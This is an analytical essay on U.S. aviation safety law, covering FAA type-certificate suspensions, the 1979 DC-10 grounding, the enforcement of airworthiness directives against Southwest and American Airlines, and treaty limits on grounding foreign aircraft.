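The FAA's standard for finding an unsafe condition may also have changed since 2019. In 2025 it grounded the MD-11 and then the DC-10 by directive without knowing the cause of the crash. If it is now willing to make that finding before the cause is known, it might well use a directive for the next unexplained pair of crashes.

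## Suspending, amending or revoking a type certificate

In 2019 the FAA told airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX but left Boeing's type certificate in force. In 1979 it had grounded the DC-10 by suspending the type certificate. The power to suspend certificates is now in section 44709, which covers every kind of aviation certificate, from a student pilot's to an airliner's. Some of its wording fits pilots better than designs. The FAA must tell the holder the "charges" or other reasons for its action, and the NTSB can replace a suspension with a fine, which would not fix a design defect.

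### From investigation to appeal

Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, the FAA may reinspect an aircraft, an engine or a design organization at any time. After a reinspection or any other investigation, it can amend, suspend or revoke "any part of a certificate" if it decides that safety and the public interest require this.

In an emergency, the FAA can act before the certificate holder has had a chance to answer, though it must still give its reasons. It can also keep the order in effect while the holder appeals to the NTSB. Without that exception, a manufacturer could keep an airliner of doubtful design flying for months by appealing.

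Before 2000, an order stayed in force during the appeal if the FAA stated that there was an emergency. Congress then gave the Board power to review that statement, as the NTSB's *Rules of Practice Governing Board Review of Federal Aviation Administration Emergency Determinations* (2003) explains. Most of the deadlines below are in the statute, but the 10 days for an appeal come from the Board's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and the 30 days for a hearing from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

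| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The holder asks the Board to review the finding of an emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order |
| The Board rules on that request | 5 days after the request |
| The holder appeals against the order itself | 10 days after the FAA serves it |
| The Board holds a hearing | 30 days after it receives the appeal |
| The Board decides the appeal | 60 days after the holder files it |

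One of the Board's administrative law judges rules on whether there is an emergency. The judge can consider evidence beyond the order's allegations, such as affidavits, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. If the judge finds no emergency, the order goes on hold until the appeal is over. Neither side can appeal that ruling to the full Board, according to FindLaw's *§ 49.821.54 Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. A single judge could therefore, in principle, return a grounded airliner to service within about a week, but the FAA could ground it again the same afternoon with an emergency directive, since the Board does not hear appeals against directives.

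In the appeal itself, the Board decides whether safety and the public interest require the order to stand. It could already reject the FAA's version of the facts, and since 2012 the statute has not required it to follow the FAA's interpretation of the rules either. The FAA therefore faces a much harder test in this appeal than when a court reviews a directive.

It is less clear who may appeal. The 1958 Act gave the right to a person "whose certificate is" affected, and the 1994 revision changed this to a person "adversely affected". An airline that flies a suspended type would easily qualify under the new wording. But the revision was expressly not meant to change the substance of the law, so the Board might hold that only the designer can appeal.

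### How the FAA uses emergency certificate actions

Suspensions of type certificates are too rare to show how the emergency exception works in practice, but the FAA regularly uses it against people and companies. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998), a study by Congress's audit agency, counted 3,742 emergency actions among cases closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, or 18% of all actions against certificates. They affected 1,563 pilot certificates, 625 medical certificates and 442 mechanic certificates, but only 118 held by airlines, airports and other operators. GAO did not list type certificates as a separate category.

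The FAA was slow to use this emergency power. In half the cases, it took more than four months to issue the order after learning of the violation, and it took 10 days or less in only 4%. The holder could keep working in the meantime. FAA officials said that they often recognize an emergency only once they have finished investigating. Since 1990 the agency had also generally made revocations take effect immediately when it judged the holder unqualified, because the holder could otherwise keep flying for months or years during an appeal. An "emergency" in this sense means that the holder should not fly while the appeal goes on, even if nothing sudden has happened.

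Lawyers who defended pilots and companies thought the FAA was using the word "emergency" too loosely. One described an emergency order that came 18 months after a policeman reported a pilot's alleged drinking. The Board normally dismisses a case if the FAA takes more than six months to notify the certificate holder, but not when the holder's basic qualifications are in question. Two of the lawyers suspected the FAA of using emergency orders to keep late cases from being dismissed. The FAA replied that it may not learn of a pilot's drunk-driving convictions for years. That is a fair answer when the agency discovers a problem late, but it doesn't explain a delay in acting on something the agency already knew.

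Of 2,311 emergency revocations, 72% ended in revocation and another 14% in suspension, and the FAA dropped fewer than 4%. GAO treated this record as indirect evidence that the FAA had used the power appropriately. The evidence is weak because it shows that most of the holders had done something wrong, but not that their cases were too urgent to wait for a hearing. At the time, the Board also could not review the FAA's finding that an emergency existed.

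The study's closest case to a type-wide suspension involved mechanics. In the FAA's Southwest region, an examiner with authority delegated by the agency had not administered the tests properly. The FAA had to re-examine nearly 200 mechanics, and it suspended those who failed or did not retake the test. As with a type certificate, a fault in one approval process put everything that depended on it in doubt.

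### What a suspension does to aircraft already flying

An amendment changes the terms of a certificate but leaves it in force, so the FAA could, for example, tighten a design's operating limits. A suspension withdraws the certificate for a fixed period or until the holder shows that it qualifies again. A revocation ends the holder's right to use the certificate, and an airline has to reapply before it can operate again. A designer would presumably have to reapply too, and certifying a new type takes five to nine years. Revocation is therefore a poor emergency measure for an airliner, especially as a suspension takes effect just as fast and the FAA can lift it in a day.

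Under the rule quoted in ARSA (2026), a type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. While a type certificate is suspended, the FAA has no approved design to check newly built aircraft against, so it cannot issue new airworthiness certificates for the type. But aircraft already in service have their own airworthiness certificates, and it isn't obvious that these lapse too.

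The regulations suggest that suspending a type certificate does not automatically end the airworthiness certificates of individual airliners. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, a standard airworthiness certificate stays in force while the aircraft is registered in the United States and properly maintained, unless the owner surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. The rule doesn't mention the type certificate. Other certificates do end automatically. A provisional airworthiness certificate lasts only as long as the matching provisional type certificate, according to the eCFR's *§ 21.217 Duration*, and a light-sport aircraft's certificate lasts only while the aircraft has no unsafe condition. The lack of a similar provision for airliners therefore looks deliberate.

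The FAA could reply that an aircraft is airworthy only if it conforms to its type certificate. The NTSB relied on that principle when it upheld the suspension of a helicopter's airworthiness certificate, in a case described by the law firm Shackelford. The owners had argued that the helicopter was safe to fly and that they had a statement about it from the French government. But the principle concerns whether an aircraft matches its approved design, and a DC-10 built to its drawings still matched them when the FAA suspended the type certificate.

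The FAA's 1979 order also ended the effect of each American DC-10's airworthiness certificate, and this is what grounded the fleet, according to Judge Robb's 1981 opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*. Section 44709 covers airworthiness certificates as well, and the court in *Morton v. Dow* (reproduced by vLex) accepted the emergency revocation of a single helicopter's certificate without a hearing. The FAA can therefore ground a type under this section, but only by acting against certificates that the owners hold, which gives the owners their own right to appeal.

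### The DC-10: directives and a lawsuit

American Airlines Flight 191 lost its left engine and pylon as it took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979. The pylon tore through hydraulic lines, and the slats on the left wing, which help it produce lift at low speed, retracted. The crew held the climb speed prescribed for an engine failure. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, that was six knots too slow to keep the left wing from stalling, and the stall warning had lost power. Everyone on board and two people on the ground died.

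The FAA began with airworthiness directives, according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* by the agency's historian, Kraus (2023). On 28 May, after investigators had found a broken bolt, it ordered airlines to inspect the pylons by midnight or stop flying. The next day it grounded the fleet until the airlines had done a more thorough inspection, to be repeated at least every ten days. On 4 June it ordered another inspection of any aircraft whose engine and pylon had been removed from the wing since the last one. American and Continental had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as a single unit, which saved American 200 hours of labour. McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine first, because a small misalignment of the combined unit could crack the pylon.

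The Airline Passengers Association thought this was not enough. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* describes the association as a "highly commercial" company that sold its members flight insurance and baggage tags. On Friday 1 June it asked the FAA to ground the aircraft. After getting no answer, it went to the federal trial court in Washington. Judge George Hart refused to order a grounding before investigators knew the cause, because of the "absolutely tremendous" effect on travellers. The association tried again, and on 5 June Judge Aubrey Robinson ordered the FAA to ground the DC-10 that night. He said passengers could otherwise suffer "irreparable damage", while "all the airlines lose is money".

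Neither judge's reasoning is entirely satisfactory. Robinson's comparison leaves out how likely another crash was, so it would justify a grounding after almost any accident. Hart thought a grounding had to wait until the probable cause was known, but the DC-10 would then have flown until the NTSB reported in December. The stronger argument for grounding was that inspectors kept finding cracks.

The FAA opposed the order, and at 9:30 that evening Robinson put it on hold until a hearing the next morning. By then the FAA had itself grounded the aircraft, and it dropped its objection. Five weeks later, an FAA spokesman told NZPA that Robinson's order still required a 24-hour delay before any DC-10 could fly again. Today a similar group would probably have to ask the FAA for a grounding first and, if it refused, petition a court of appeals rather than a trial court.

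### The order of 6 June

Late on 5 June, FAA headquarters learned of cracks in two American Airlines DC-10s that had already passed inspection. The cracks appeared unrelated to the forklift. Officials telephoned the Administrator, Langhorne Bond, in London, and he agreed to a grounding. Kraus quotes an FAA spokesman as saying the only issue was procedural. Nobody had grounded so large a fleet before, and the agency wanted to be sure its order "can't be overturned in court".

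Accounts differ on the time. Robb puts the decision at 2:20 a.m., while Kraus gives both 5:45 and 6:48 a.m. for the grounding. All three times may be right. Time reports that an FAA official handed the order to the president of McDonnell Douglas in Los Angeles at 3:48 a.m., which was 6:48 a.m. in Washington.

The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate without finding that the aircraft broke the rules. In the text reprinted in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), it said that inspections were still finding cracks and that the aircraft "may not meet" the certification standards. It had also begun to audit its original approval, and the first results suggested that the pylon might not comply with section 25.571. That section required a designer to show either that a critical part would withstand repeated loads or that the aircraft would survive the part's failure. The suspension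 was to last until the FAA found that the DC-10 met the standards.

Serious doubt about a design's safety can be enough to suspend its type certificate, because the statute's test is whether safety requires action. The FAA also issues a type certificate only after finding that the design is safe, so if it no longer believes that finding, it has little reason to leave the certificate in force while it checks. The danger of suspending on doubt is that any design can come under suspicion after a crash. In this case the doubt was serious because cracks had appeared on aircraft that had passed inspection, so repeating the same inspections would not have settled it.

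The FAA relied on section 609 of the 1958 Act, now section 44709, and on section 1005(a), the predecessor of section 46105(c). It may have cited both as a precaution, since the NTSB could reverse a suspension under section 609 but not one under section 1005(a).

McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted". It objected that the defects had appeared only on the series 10, the shorter-range model, and blamed airlines for ignoring its maintenance instructions. The objection about the series 10 is not very persuasive, because the engine and pylon assembly was almost identical on the longer-range models. But the company was largely right about maintenance. According to Robb, the FAA later checked the maintenance records and concluded that the forklift method had caused the two American Airlines cracks after all. The decisive evidence was therefore misleading, although a crack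 in a United Airlines DC-10 apparently had another cause.

Others thought Bond had done too little. Time reported that the pilots' union wanted the FAA to re-examine the whole aircraft. *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (1979), in The Press, reported that the passengers' association told a House subcommittee Bond should lose his job for waiting so long. They had some reason to distrust the FAA. After a DC-10's cargo door blew off in 1972, the agency had let the manufacturer fix the problem voluntarily, and in 1974 another door failure killed 346 people near Paris.

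### How the suspension ended

On 7 June, after the suspension, the FAA's chief counsel ordered two formal investigations, one of the airlines' maintenance and one of the DC-10's certification. Section 609 did not require a formal inquiry before a suspension, and the FAA had been collecting evidence since the day of the crash.

The investigators found weaknesses in the original approval. Kraus reports that McDonnell Douglas's analysis of what would happen if part of the pylon broke had overlooked some combinations of failures, and that the company had not updated the analysis when it fitted heavier engines in 1976. Thirty-one aircraft had pylons with loose, failed or missing fasteners. These findings gave the FAA a better case than it had on 6 June because they concerned the designer's own work.

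McDonnell Douglas appealed to the NTSB on 15 June, claiming that the order lacked "substantial, reliable, and probative evidence". Judge William Fowler opened a hearing on 2 July, but the Board's members stopped it the same day. Kraus treats the case as having ended when the FAA lifted the suspension. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979), a newspaper report from the time, suggests that the company came closer to winning. It says that Fowler ruled around 11 July that he would lift the suspension in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The report wrongly places Fowler on the Supreme Court, so its other details may also be wrong.

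The FAA's lawyer told Bloxham that the DC-10s would stay grounded anyway because of a separate order. That order was probably the regulation best known for barring foreign DC-10s, though Robb described it as covering every DC-10 in American airspace. If so, the FAA had a second ban that the NTSB could not lift.

On 13 July, after 37 days, the FAA restored the type certificate. Fowler's deadline may have influenced the timing, but the agency had received the last two of its own three investigation reports on 9 July and was probably almost ready anyway. It replaced the suspension with directives that required inspections of the pylons and slats, and changes to the stall warning system, before each aircraft flew again. Under one directive, installing an engine and pylon as a single assembly made the aircraft unairworthy, which ended the forklift method.

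American paid a fine of $500,000 and Continental $100,000 for the maintenance practice, and McDonnell Douglas paid $300,000 for lapses in quality control. In January 1980, after McDonnell Douglas had produced more than 5,000 pages of calculations, a team of experts from the FAA, the Air Force and outside government concluded that the pylon's design was sound and met all the rules. The FAA had therefore suspended the approval of a compliant design, chiefly because of how two airlines had maintained the aircraft. This doesn't mean that the suspension was a mistake, since nobody could have known the team's conclusion the previous June.

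If today's timetable had applied, McDonnell Douglas could have asked for a review of the emergency by 8 June and had an answer by 13 June. It would probably have lost, since unexplained cracks on inspected aircraft are good evidence of an emergency. The Board would have had until 14 August to decide the appeal, a month after the grounding actually ended.

### Why the FAA used a directive in 2025

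The MD-11 accident at Louisville in 2025 closely resembled the one at Chicago, but the FAA responded with an emergency directive rather than a suspension. The 1979 suspension appears to be the only one the FAA has imposed on a large jet.

The way the FAA now writes directives probably explains much of the change. The directives of May and June 1979 required specific inspections and let each aircraft fly once it had passed. When the FAA stopped trusting the inspections, it suspended the type certificate. The MD-11 directive required an inspection method that the FAA had not yet approved, so it grounded the fleet as a suspension would have, but without a second set of legal steps to return the aircraft to service.

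Appeals are probably another reason for the FAA to prefer a directive to a suspension, particularly a few days after a crash, when it has little evidence. The changes of 2000 and 2012 strengthened the NTSB's position when a manufacturer challenges a suspension, but the Board has no authority over directives.

Issuing a directive also implies less fault by the designer than suspending the certificate does. In 1979 the FAA publicly doubted whether McDonnell Douglas had met the certification rules, and the company contested this. In 2025 Boeing itself had recommended grounding the MD-11. The MD-11 was no longer in production, so suspending its certificate would have done little beyond grounding the existing aircraft, which a directive does more simply.

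The one advantage of a suspension in 2025 would have been that a single order could have covered the MD-11, MD-10 and DC-10 from the start, because they share a certificate. The FAA instead needed a second directive six days later to add the older models. It is debatable whether grounding the DC-10 sooner would have been better, since nobody had reported a fault in one.

A suspension would be most useful against a design still in production. Boeing kept building the 737 MAX after the FAA grounded it in March 2019, and by that October at least 300 undelivered jets were parked at Boeing sites around the country, according to The Air Current. A suspension would also have called into question Boeing's right to keep building them.

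## Whom a directive binds and how compliance is enforced

An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, whereas a suspension takes away the designer's approval. Under section 39.7 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who operates a product that does not meet an applicable directive violates that section. Section 39.9 makes each use a separate violation, so an airline that flies one unrepaired jet six times a day commits six violations a day.

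The violation is flying without the required work, so an owner who leaves an aircraft in its hangar past the deadline breaks neither section. A directive that requires work before further flight grounds every aircraft it covers until the work is done. Neither section mentions knowledge or fault. An airline that trusted a contractor's signature is still in violation if the contractor did the work incorrectly, although the FAA may consider that when it chooses a penalty.

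The eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping an aircraft airworthy, a duty that expressly includes complying with directives. The same section forbids anyone to perform maintenance except as the regulations prescribe, so a mechanic who does the work badly may also be responsible, under a separate rule.

### What the maker has to do

Section 21.99, part of the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, sets out the designer's duties. If the FAA issues a directive and finds that the design must change, it can ask the holder of the type certificate to submit a suitable change for approval. Once the FAA approves the change, the holder must make the technical data available to every operator of the existing aircraft. The FAA also expects the holder to build the correction into new production.

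Section 21.99 sets no deadline for the new design and does not require the maker to pay for repairs. The operator therefore depends on the maker for a remedy but breaks the law by flying without one. FedEx could not fly its MD-11s until the FAA had approved Boeing's repair method. The duty must fall on the operator, though this looks unfair to an airline that had no part in the design, because only the operator can keep an aircraft on the ground. A duty on the maker alone would leave the operator free to fly.

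The manufacturer often writes a directive's detailed instructions. The directive may incorporate one of the manufacturer's service documents, which then binds operators as part of the directive. If the two conflict, operators must follow the directive under section 39.27.

A similarly structured rule for AI models would bind deployers, and would bind developers only if they ran the model themselves. Requiring developers to supply a fix would take a separate rule.

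### How the FAA checks

Every civil aircraft in the United States needs a registration, so the FAA knows whom to notify and whose aircraft to inspect. Section 91.417 of its regulations requires the owner or operator to keep a record of each applicable directive, how they complied with it and, if it requires repeated inspections, when the next one is due. The record passes to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. A certificated mechanic signs for the work and can lose that certificate for signing falsely. FAA inspectors can compare these records with the aircraft, and each large airline has a principal inspector who deals with the airline regularly.

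The penalties apply per violation, which for a directive normally means per flight. The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) gives these maximum amounts:

| Who breaks the rule | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 |
| An individual or small business | $17,062 |
| A pilot or other member of the crew, acting as such | $1,875 |
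| A designer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information when seeking or holding a type certificate | $1,212,278 |

In 2024, Congress raised the figure for companies from $41,577. The amounts normally rise with inflation every January, but they did not in 2026 because the government shutdown the previous autumn prevented statisticians from producing the October price index. According to the Department of Labor (2026), the statute allows no other way of calculating the increase. The White House Office of Management and Budget therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

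The FAA usually asks for much less than the maximum. In July 2024 it proposed a $400,000 penalty against the cargo airline Kalitta Air for allegedly flying a Boeing 777 on 44 flights without updating its flight manual as a directive required (FAA, 2024). That is about $9,000 a flight. The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificates of airlines, pilots and mechanics.

### Permission to do it differently

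Because the rule is so strict, the FAA allows exceptions. Under section 39.19, anyone may propose an *alternative method of compliance*, meaning a different way of dealing with the unsafe condition or a different deadline. The proposal must provide an acceptable level of safety. The operator normally sends it to its principal inspector, who may add comments before forwarding it to the manager of the FAA office named in the directive. The operator may use the alternative only if that manager approves it. The same office can tell other operators which alternatives it has approved.

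An airline can seek approval for its own method before a flight by arguing that it is just as safe, but if it flies without approval, that argument is no defence under section 39.7.

The other exception is for an aircraft that is away from a repair facility when its deadline arrives. Section 39.23 allows the operator to fly it to one. Some airlines have that authority in the documents that govern their operations, and other operators can ask the local FAA office for a *special flight permit*. The FAA may attach conditions, or refuse if it thinks the aircraft cannot make the trip safely. A directive may also restrict these permits, as the MD-11 directive did.

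### Southwest and the missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights after the first 35,000. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told the FAA the next day.

The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest should have made sure the aircraft stopped flying. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector instead encouraged the airline to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a penalty. Southwest flew the aircraft on another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When it inspected them, it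 found cracks in five.

Responsibility extended beyond the principal inspector. Southwest had been flying in violation for up to nine months before it noticed. FAA inspectors had not reviewed its system for complying with directives since 1999, and had gone at least five years without completing 21 key inspections of the airline. The Southwest manager responsible for both directives and voluntary disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same principal inspector and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the FAA. Registration and records make it possible to find a violation, but someone at the FAA still has to look for it and be willing to act.

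Two other FAA inspectors did object, and took their complaint to Congress. The FAA had begun enforcement only in November 2007, and on 6 March 2008 it proposed a $10.2 million penalty. A week later Southwest grounded 41 jets over its inspections for structural cracks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest Airlines grounds 41 jets* reported.

Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, or about $125 for each of the 59,791 flights reported by AviationPros. At today's maximum, the same flights would in theory expose an airline to a penalty of about $4.5 billion. No regulator would seek that much, so for a large fleet the statutory maximum mostly gives the FAA leverage in negotiations. Southwest was to pay in three instalments, and would owe another $7.5 million if it failed to meet 13 further safety requirements, according to NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections*. The safety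 requirements were probably worth more to the FAA than the money, since they could include changes in staffing, manuals and training that went beyond its regulations.

The Inspector General recommended that a second official review each voluntary disclosure, and that the FAA rotate its supervisory inspectors so they would not become too close to one airline. The FAA accepted only the first proposal. An independent team appointed by the Secretary of Transportation also opposed compulsory rotation. Two of its members, Stimpson and McCabe, argued in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (2008) that detailed knowledge of an airline takes time to build, and that the FAA could instead review any office whose managers had stayed for more than three years.

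### American and the wiring

The FAA ordered a nationwide audit of compliance with directives, and inspectors soon found problems at American Airlines, which had about 300 jets in the MD-80 family. The problems involved the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model DC-9-81 (MD-81)* (2006), which required a one-time inspection of a bundle of wires in the jets' wheel wells for chafing and signs of arcing (current jumping from a damaged wire).

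American said it had done the work. The FAA checked eight aircraft at Tulsa and found that seven did not comply, according to AIN (2010). On 7 April 2008 it checked nine more at Dallas, and eight failed. American's own mechanics inspected a tenth, and it also failed. The next day the airline began grounding the fleet, inspecting each aircraft again and redoing the work where necessary. Of the 300 aircraft, 286 did not comply.

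Stimpson and McCabe put the cancellations at 3,100 flights over four days, affecting more than 250,000 passengers. The FAA did not have to order this grounding, because American knew the FAA was about to take enforcement action, and after the inspections the airline could not credibly have claimed to believe that its aircraft complied.

In a statement carried by AviTrader, American said these were "detailed, technical compliance issues and not safety-of-flight issues". The FAA's concerns included the spacing of the ties around the wires and the direction in which some clips faced. The distinction has some merit but is less clear than the airline suggested, because ties and clips keep a bundle of wires from rubbing against something. If American thought a different arrangement was just as good, it could have asked the FAA to approve it before flying.

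It is harder to show that the aircraft had to stop flying that week. The directive's docket number dates from 2001, so the FAA had apparently taken about five years to issue a final rule on the problem. A few more days of flying while American corrected the aircraft one by one would have added little to the risk. The FAA could lawfully have allowed this, since section 39.19 also covers changes to a deadline. But it had just faced congressional hearings about its leniency towards Southwest, and was in a poor position to give another airline extra time.

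The independent team still concluded that the FAA should keep an "unambiguous right to ground" any aircraft that does not comply with a directive, without first assessing the risk. That is the right rule for an inspector standing beside an aircraft. The FAA already decided that the condition was unsafe when it wrote the directive, and an inspector who had to prove it again would rarely be able to ground anything. That reasoning is a weaker argument against letting a senior manager, who has time to consider the evidence, extend a deadline for a whole fleet. The team also proposed letting airlines ask the FAA to audit their progress before a deadline, which might have exposed American's mistakes while there was still time to correct them.

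A separate group, with members from the FAA, Boeing and Northwest Airlines, examined the directive in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006–15–15, Process Review Technical Report* (2009). Its follow-up report, FAA (2009), mentions "instances where good judgment was not exercised" and notes that the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA's specialists in operation and maintenance, had not fully taken part in the process for issuing directives.

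#### What American paid

In August 2010 the FAA proposed a penalty of $24.2 million. It covered 14,278 flights, according to News On 6 (2010). The previous record was $9.5 million, against Eastern Airlines in 1987 (Associated Press, 2010).

An FAA spokesman told AIN that the size of the penalty was simply a matter of mathematics, but the FAA chose the amount per flight. It proposed about $1,700 a flight for American and about $170 for Southwest, although Southwest had missed inspections for cracks and some of its aircraft turned out to have them. The FAA may have given Southwest credit for reporting itself, and the spokesman complained that American "kept telling us the problem was fixed when it wasn't". Even so, a rate ten times higher for American is difficult to justify by the danger to passengers.

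American never paid the penalty in that form. Its parent company went bankrupt, and in 2013 it settled the wiring case and others for $24.9 million, against potential fines of up to $162 million, according to CBS News' *American Airlines settles safety claims for $24.9M*. Law360's *AMR Ends FAA Violation Allegations With $25M Claim* describes that sum as an allowed general unsecured claim. The FAA therefore became one of the company's creditors, and the $24.9 million is the value of its claim, not a confirmed cash payment. The four days of cancelled flights punished the airline much sooner, before anyone had proposed a fine.

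### Foreign aircraft and the Chicago Convention

The FAA has much less power over an aircraft registered abroad. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, leaves decisions about an aircraft's airworthiness to the country that registers it. Under Article 33, other countries must recognize that country's airworthiness certificates if it issues them under standards at least as strict as the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the treaty created.

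The DC-10 grounding of 1979 tested this arrangement. After the FAA suspended the type certificate, several European governments provisionally suspended the airworthiness certificates of their own DC-10s. Their experts then agreed on a special inspection and maintenance programme, which a meeting of 14 countries and 13 airlines approved at Zurich on 18 June. The next day Britain made the programme compulsory through its own airworthiness directive and restored its certificates. Other European countries did much the same. But the FAA kept its regulation in force, so British DC-10s still could not land in New York.

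British Caledonian and other foreign airlines challenged the regulation in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The FAA could refuse to recognize the foreign governments' certificates only if those governments did not meet the minimum standards, and the court found that the agency had never questioned whether they did. The Federal Aviation Act also required the agency to act consistently with treaties. The court therefore set the regulation aside.

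The government argued that courts could not enforce Article 33 without further legislation. Robb disagreed, because ICAO rather than each country sets the minimum standards, so Congress had nothing left to do. The government also relied on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace temporarily in an emergency. Robb read it as covering dangerous or sensitive places, where conditions on the ground might justify excluding every aircraft, and held that it did not let a country exclude one model because of doubts about its design.

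A better argument was that the foreign certificates depended on the American type certificate, which the FAA had suspended. If the FAA no longer vouched for the design, other countries perhaps had no sound basis for certifying it. Robb did not decide whether this argument could ever succeed, but he found no evidence that the countries had relied on the American certificate in this way. Britain had asked for additional evidence about metal fatigue, including test data that the FAA had not required.

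At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the FAA had not questioned the foreign standards, but said it had "reserved" that argument as a fallback. Robb recognized that such an accusation would be diplomatically sensitive, but said the government must "grasp that nettle" if it wanted to rely on the argument.

The decision is uncomfortable because it left the FAA able to protect people under the flight path from a faulty American aircraft but not from an equally dangerous British one. The Europeans had, however, designed an inspection programme to address the danger, and on the day Britain restored its certificates the FAA confirmed to the British authority that the engine and pylon assembly was its only area of concern. The treaty would have little value if each country could override another's careful judgement merely because it preferred its own.

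### Whether the MAX order was consistent with that ruling

Forty years later, in 2019, the FAA banned the 737 MAX from all U.S. territory, including foreign airlines' aircraft. It based the order on similarities between two crashes. The FAA did not mention the Chicago Convention or question any foreign government's standards, so by Robb's reasoning it made the same mistake again.

The FAA could reply, not very convincingly, that it used a stronger power this time. Section 46105(c) lets it act "without regard to this part", and the duty to respect treaties, now in section 40105, is in that part of the statute. But Congress added the phrase in a revision that was not supposed to change the law, and the 1979 regulation also took effect without notice under the predecessor of section 46105(c). Even if section 40105 did not apply, Article 33 would still be binding law.

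The argument that Robb left open would be even less useful. The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate in 1979 but left Boeing's in force in 2019, so any foreign certificate that depended on American approval still had it.

To satisfy the ruling, the FAA would have had to say that foreign governments' standards were too low. That would have been awkward because the MAX was an American design the FAA had approved, and some of those governments had grounded it before the FAA did.

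The practical conflict was small for the same reason. The American ban had no further effect on an airline whose own government had already grounded the MAX. Only an airline whose government still considered the MAX fit to fly would have had a strong case, and it would have had to petition within 60 days to fly a model that had just crashed twice. The foreign part of the order was therefore probably unlawful as applied to such an airline, but hardly any airline had a reason to challenge it.

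The FAA took a position much closer to Robb's when it lifted the order in 2020 and left foreign aircraft subject to their home countries' requirements.

### How other countries take up American directives

An American directive usually becomes binding on foreign aircraft through a decision by another government. In 1979 the FAA routinely sent its DC-10 directives to foreign operators, but it legally required only operators of American-registered aircraft to comply. Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the country responsible for an aircraft's design sends its mandatory safety information to the countries where the aircraft are registered. Each country may adopt the information directly or assess it and take its own action.

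The European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes American directives in its database, including the FAA's 2006 directive on MD-80 wiring. The FAA, in turn, usually issues a directive on a foreign design because the authority responsible for that design has found it unsafe, as with the French-built Elixir.

Most governments have good reason to follow the country that approved the design, because its regulator has the closest access to the manufacturer and the original test data. But they may return an aircraft to service before that country does, as the Europeans did with the DC-10, or ground it earlier, as China and the European Union did with the MAX.

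## How a directive names its products, and how one could name an AI model

The FAA specifies which aircraft a directive covers in one paragraph, the *applicability statement*. A mechanic carrying out the directive and a foreign regulator deciding whether to adopt it both need this information first.

The simplest statements give a maker and its models. One sample in a 2012 FAA advisory circular covers the Hawker Beechcraft 1900, 1900C and 1900D. Because it gives no serial numbers, it applies to every aircraft of those models. A narrower sample applies only to 1900Ds with serial numbers UE-1 to UE-439, which would suit a fault that the factory corrected at a known point. Another applies to certain Learjets only if someone has modified them under one of three *supplemental type certificates*, the FAA's approvals for changes to an existing design. A statement can also list the part numbers of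 installed components, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (AD)*. Several samples include the words "certificated in any category", so an owner can't avoid the directive by holding an unusual kind of airworthiness certificate.

The FAA can be this exact because models and individual aircraft are already identified before an emergency. It takes the model names from the *type certificate data sheet*, which lists the models approved under each type certificate. Every aircraft carries a fireproof plate with its builder, model and serial number, and its registration links it to an owner and an address. An owner can usually tell within minutes whether a directive applies.

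### Altered aircraft

Under section 39.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a directive applies to an aircraft even if its owner has changed the part that the directive concerns. If the change affects the owner's ability to do the required work, section 39.17 requires the owner to ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance. An owner who can show that the change eliminated the danger need not propose further work, and the FAA may approve doing nothing. The FAA used to print standard provisions like these in individual directives. It moved them into part 39 in 2002, explaining that many operators had complained about the boilerplate.

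Section 39.15 rightly puts the burden of proof on the owner. Without it, each owner could privately decide that a modification had solved the problem, and the FAA might learn otherwise only from an accident. The rule is also easy to apply, because altering an aircraft does not change its serial number, so an inspector can still see that the directive covers it.

### The door plug on the 737-9

The Boeing 737-9, sold as the 737 MAX 9, has an opening for an extra exit on each side of the rear cabin. Airlines that need the exit for a dense seating layout have a working door there. Others have a deactivated door or a door plug, a panel that looks like ordinary cabin wall from the inside. One of these plugs blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 on 5 January 2024.

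The next day the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) grounded 737-9s "with a mid cabin door plug installed". That phrase excluded 737-9s with a door in the opening. Gulf News' *flydubai's 3 Boeing 737 MAX 9 planes unaffected by FAA grounding* (2024) reported that Flydubai kept its three 737-9s in service because they had deactivated doors. Aviacionline's *Six airlines maintain flight operations with Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft* counted 27 aircraft that kept flying because they had doors instead of plugs, 11 of them with working exits.

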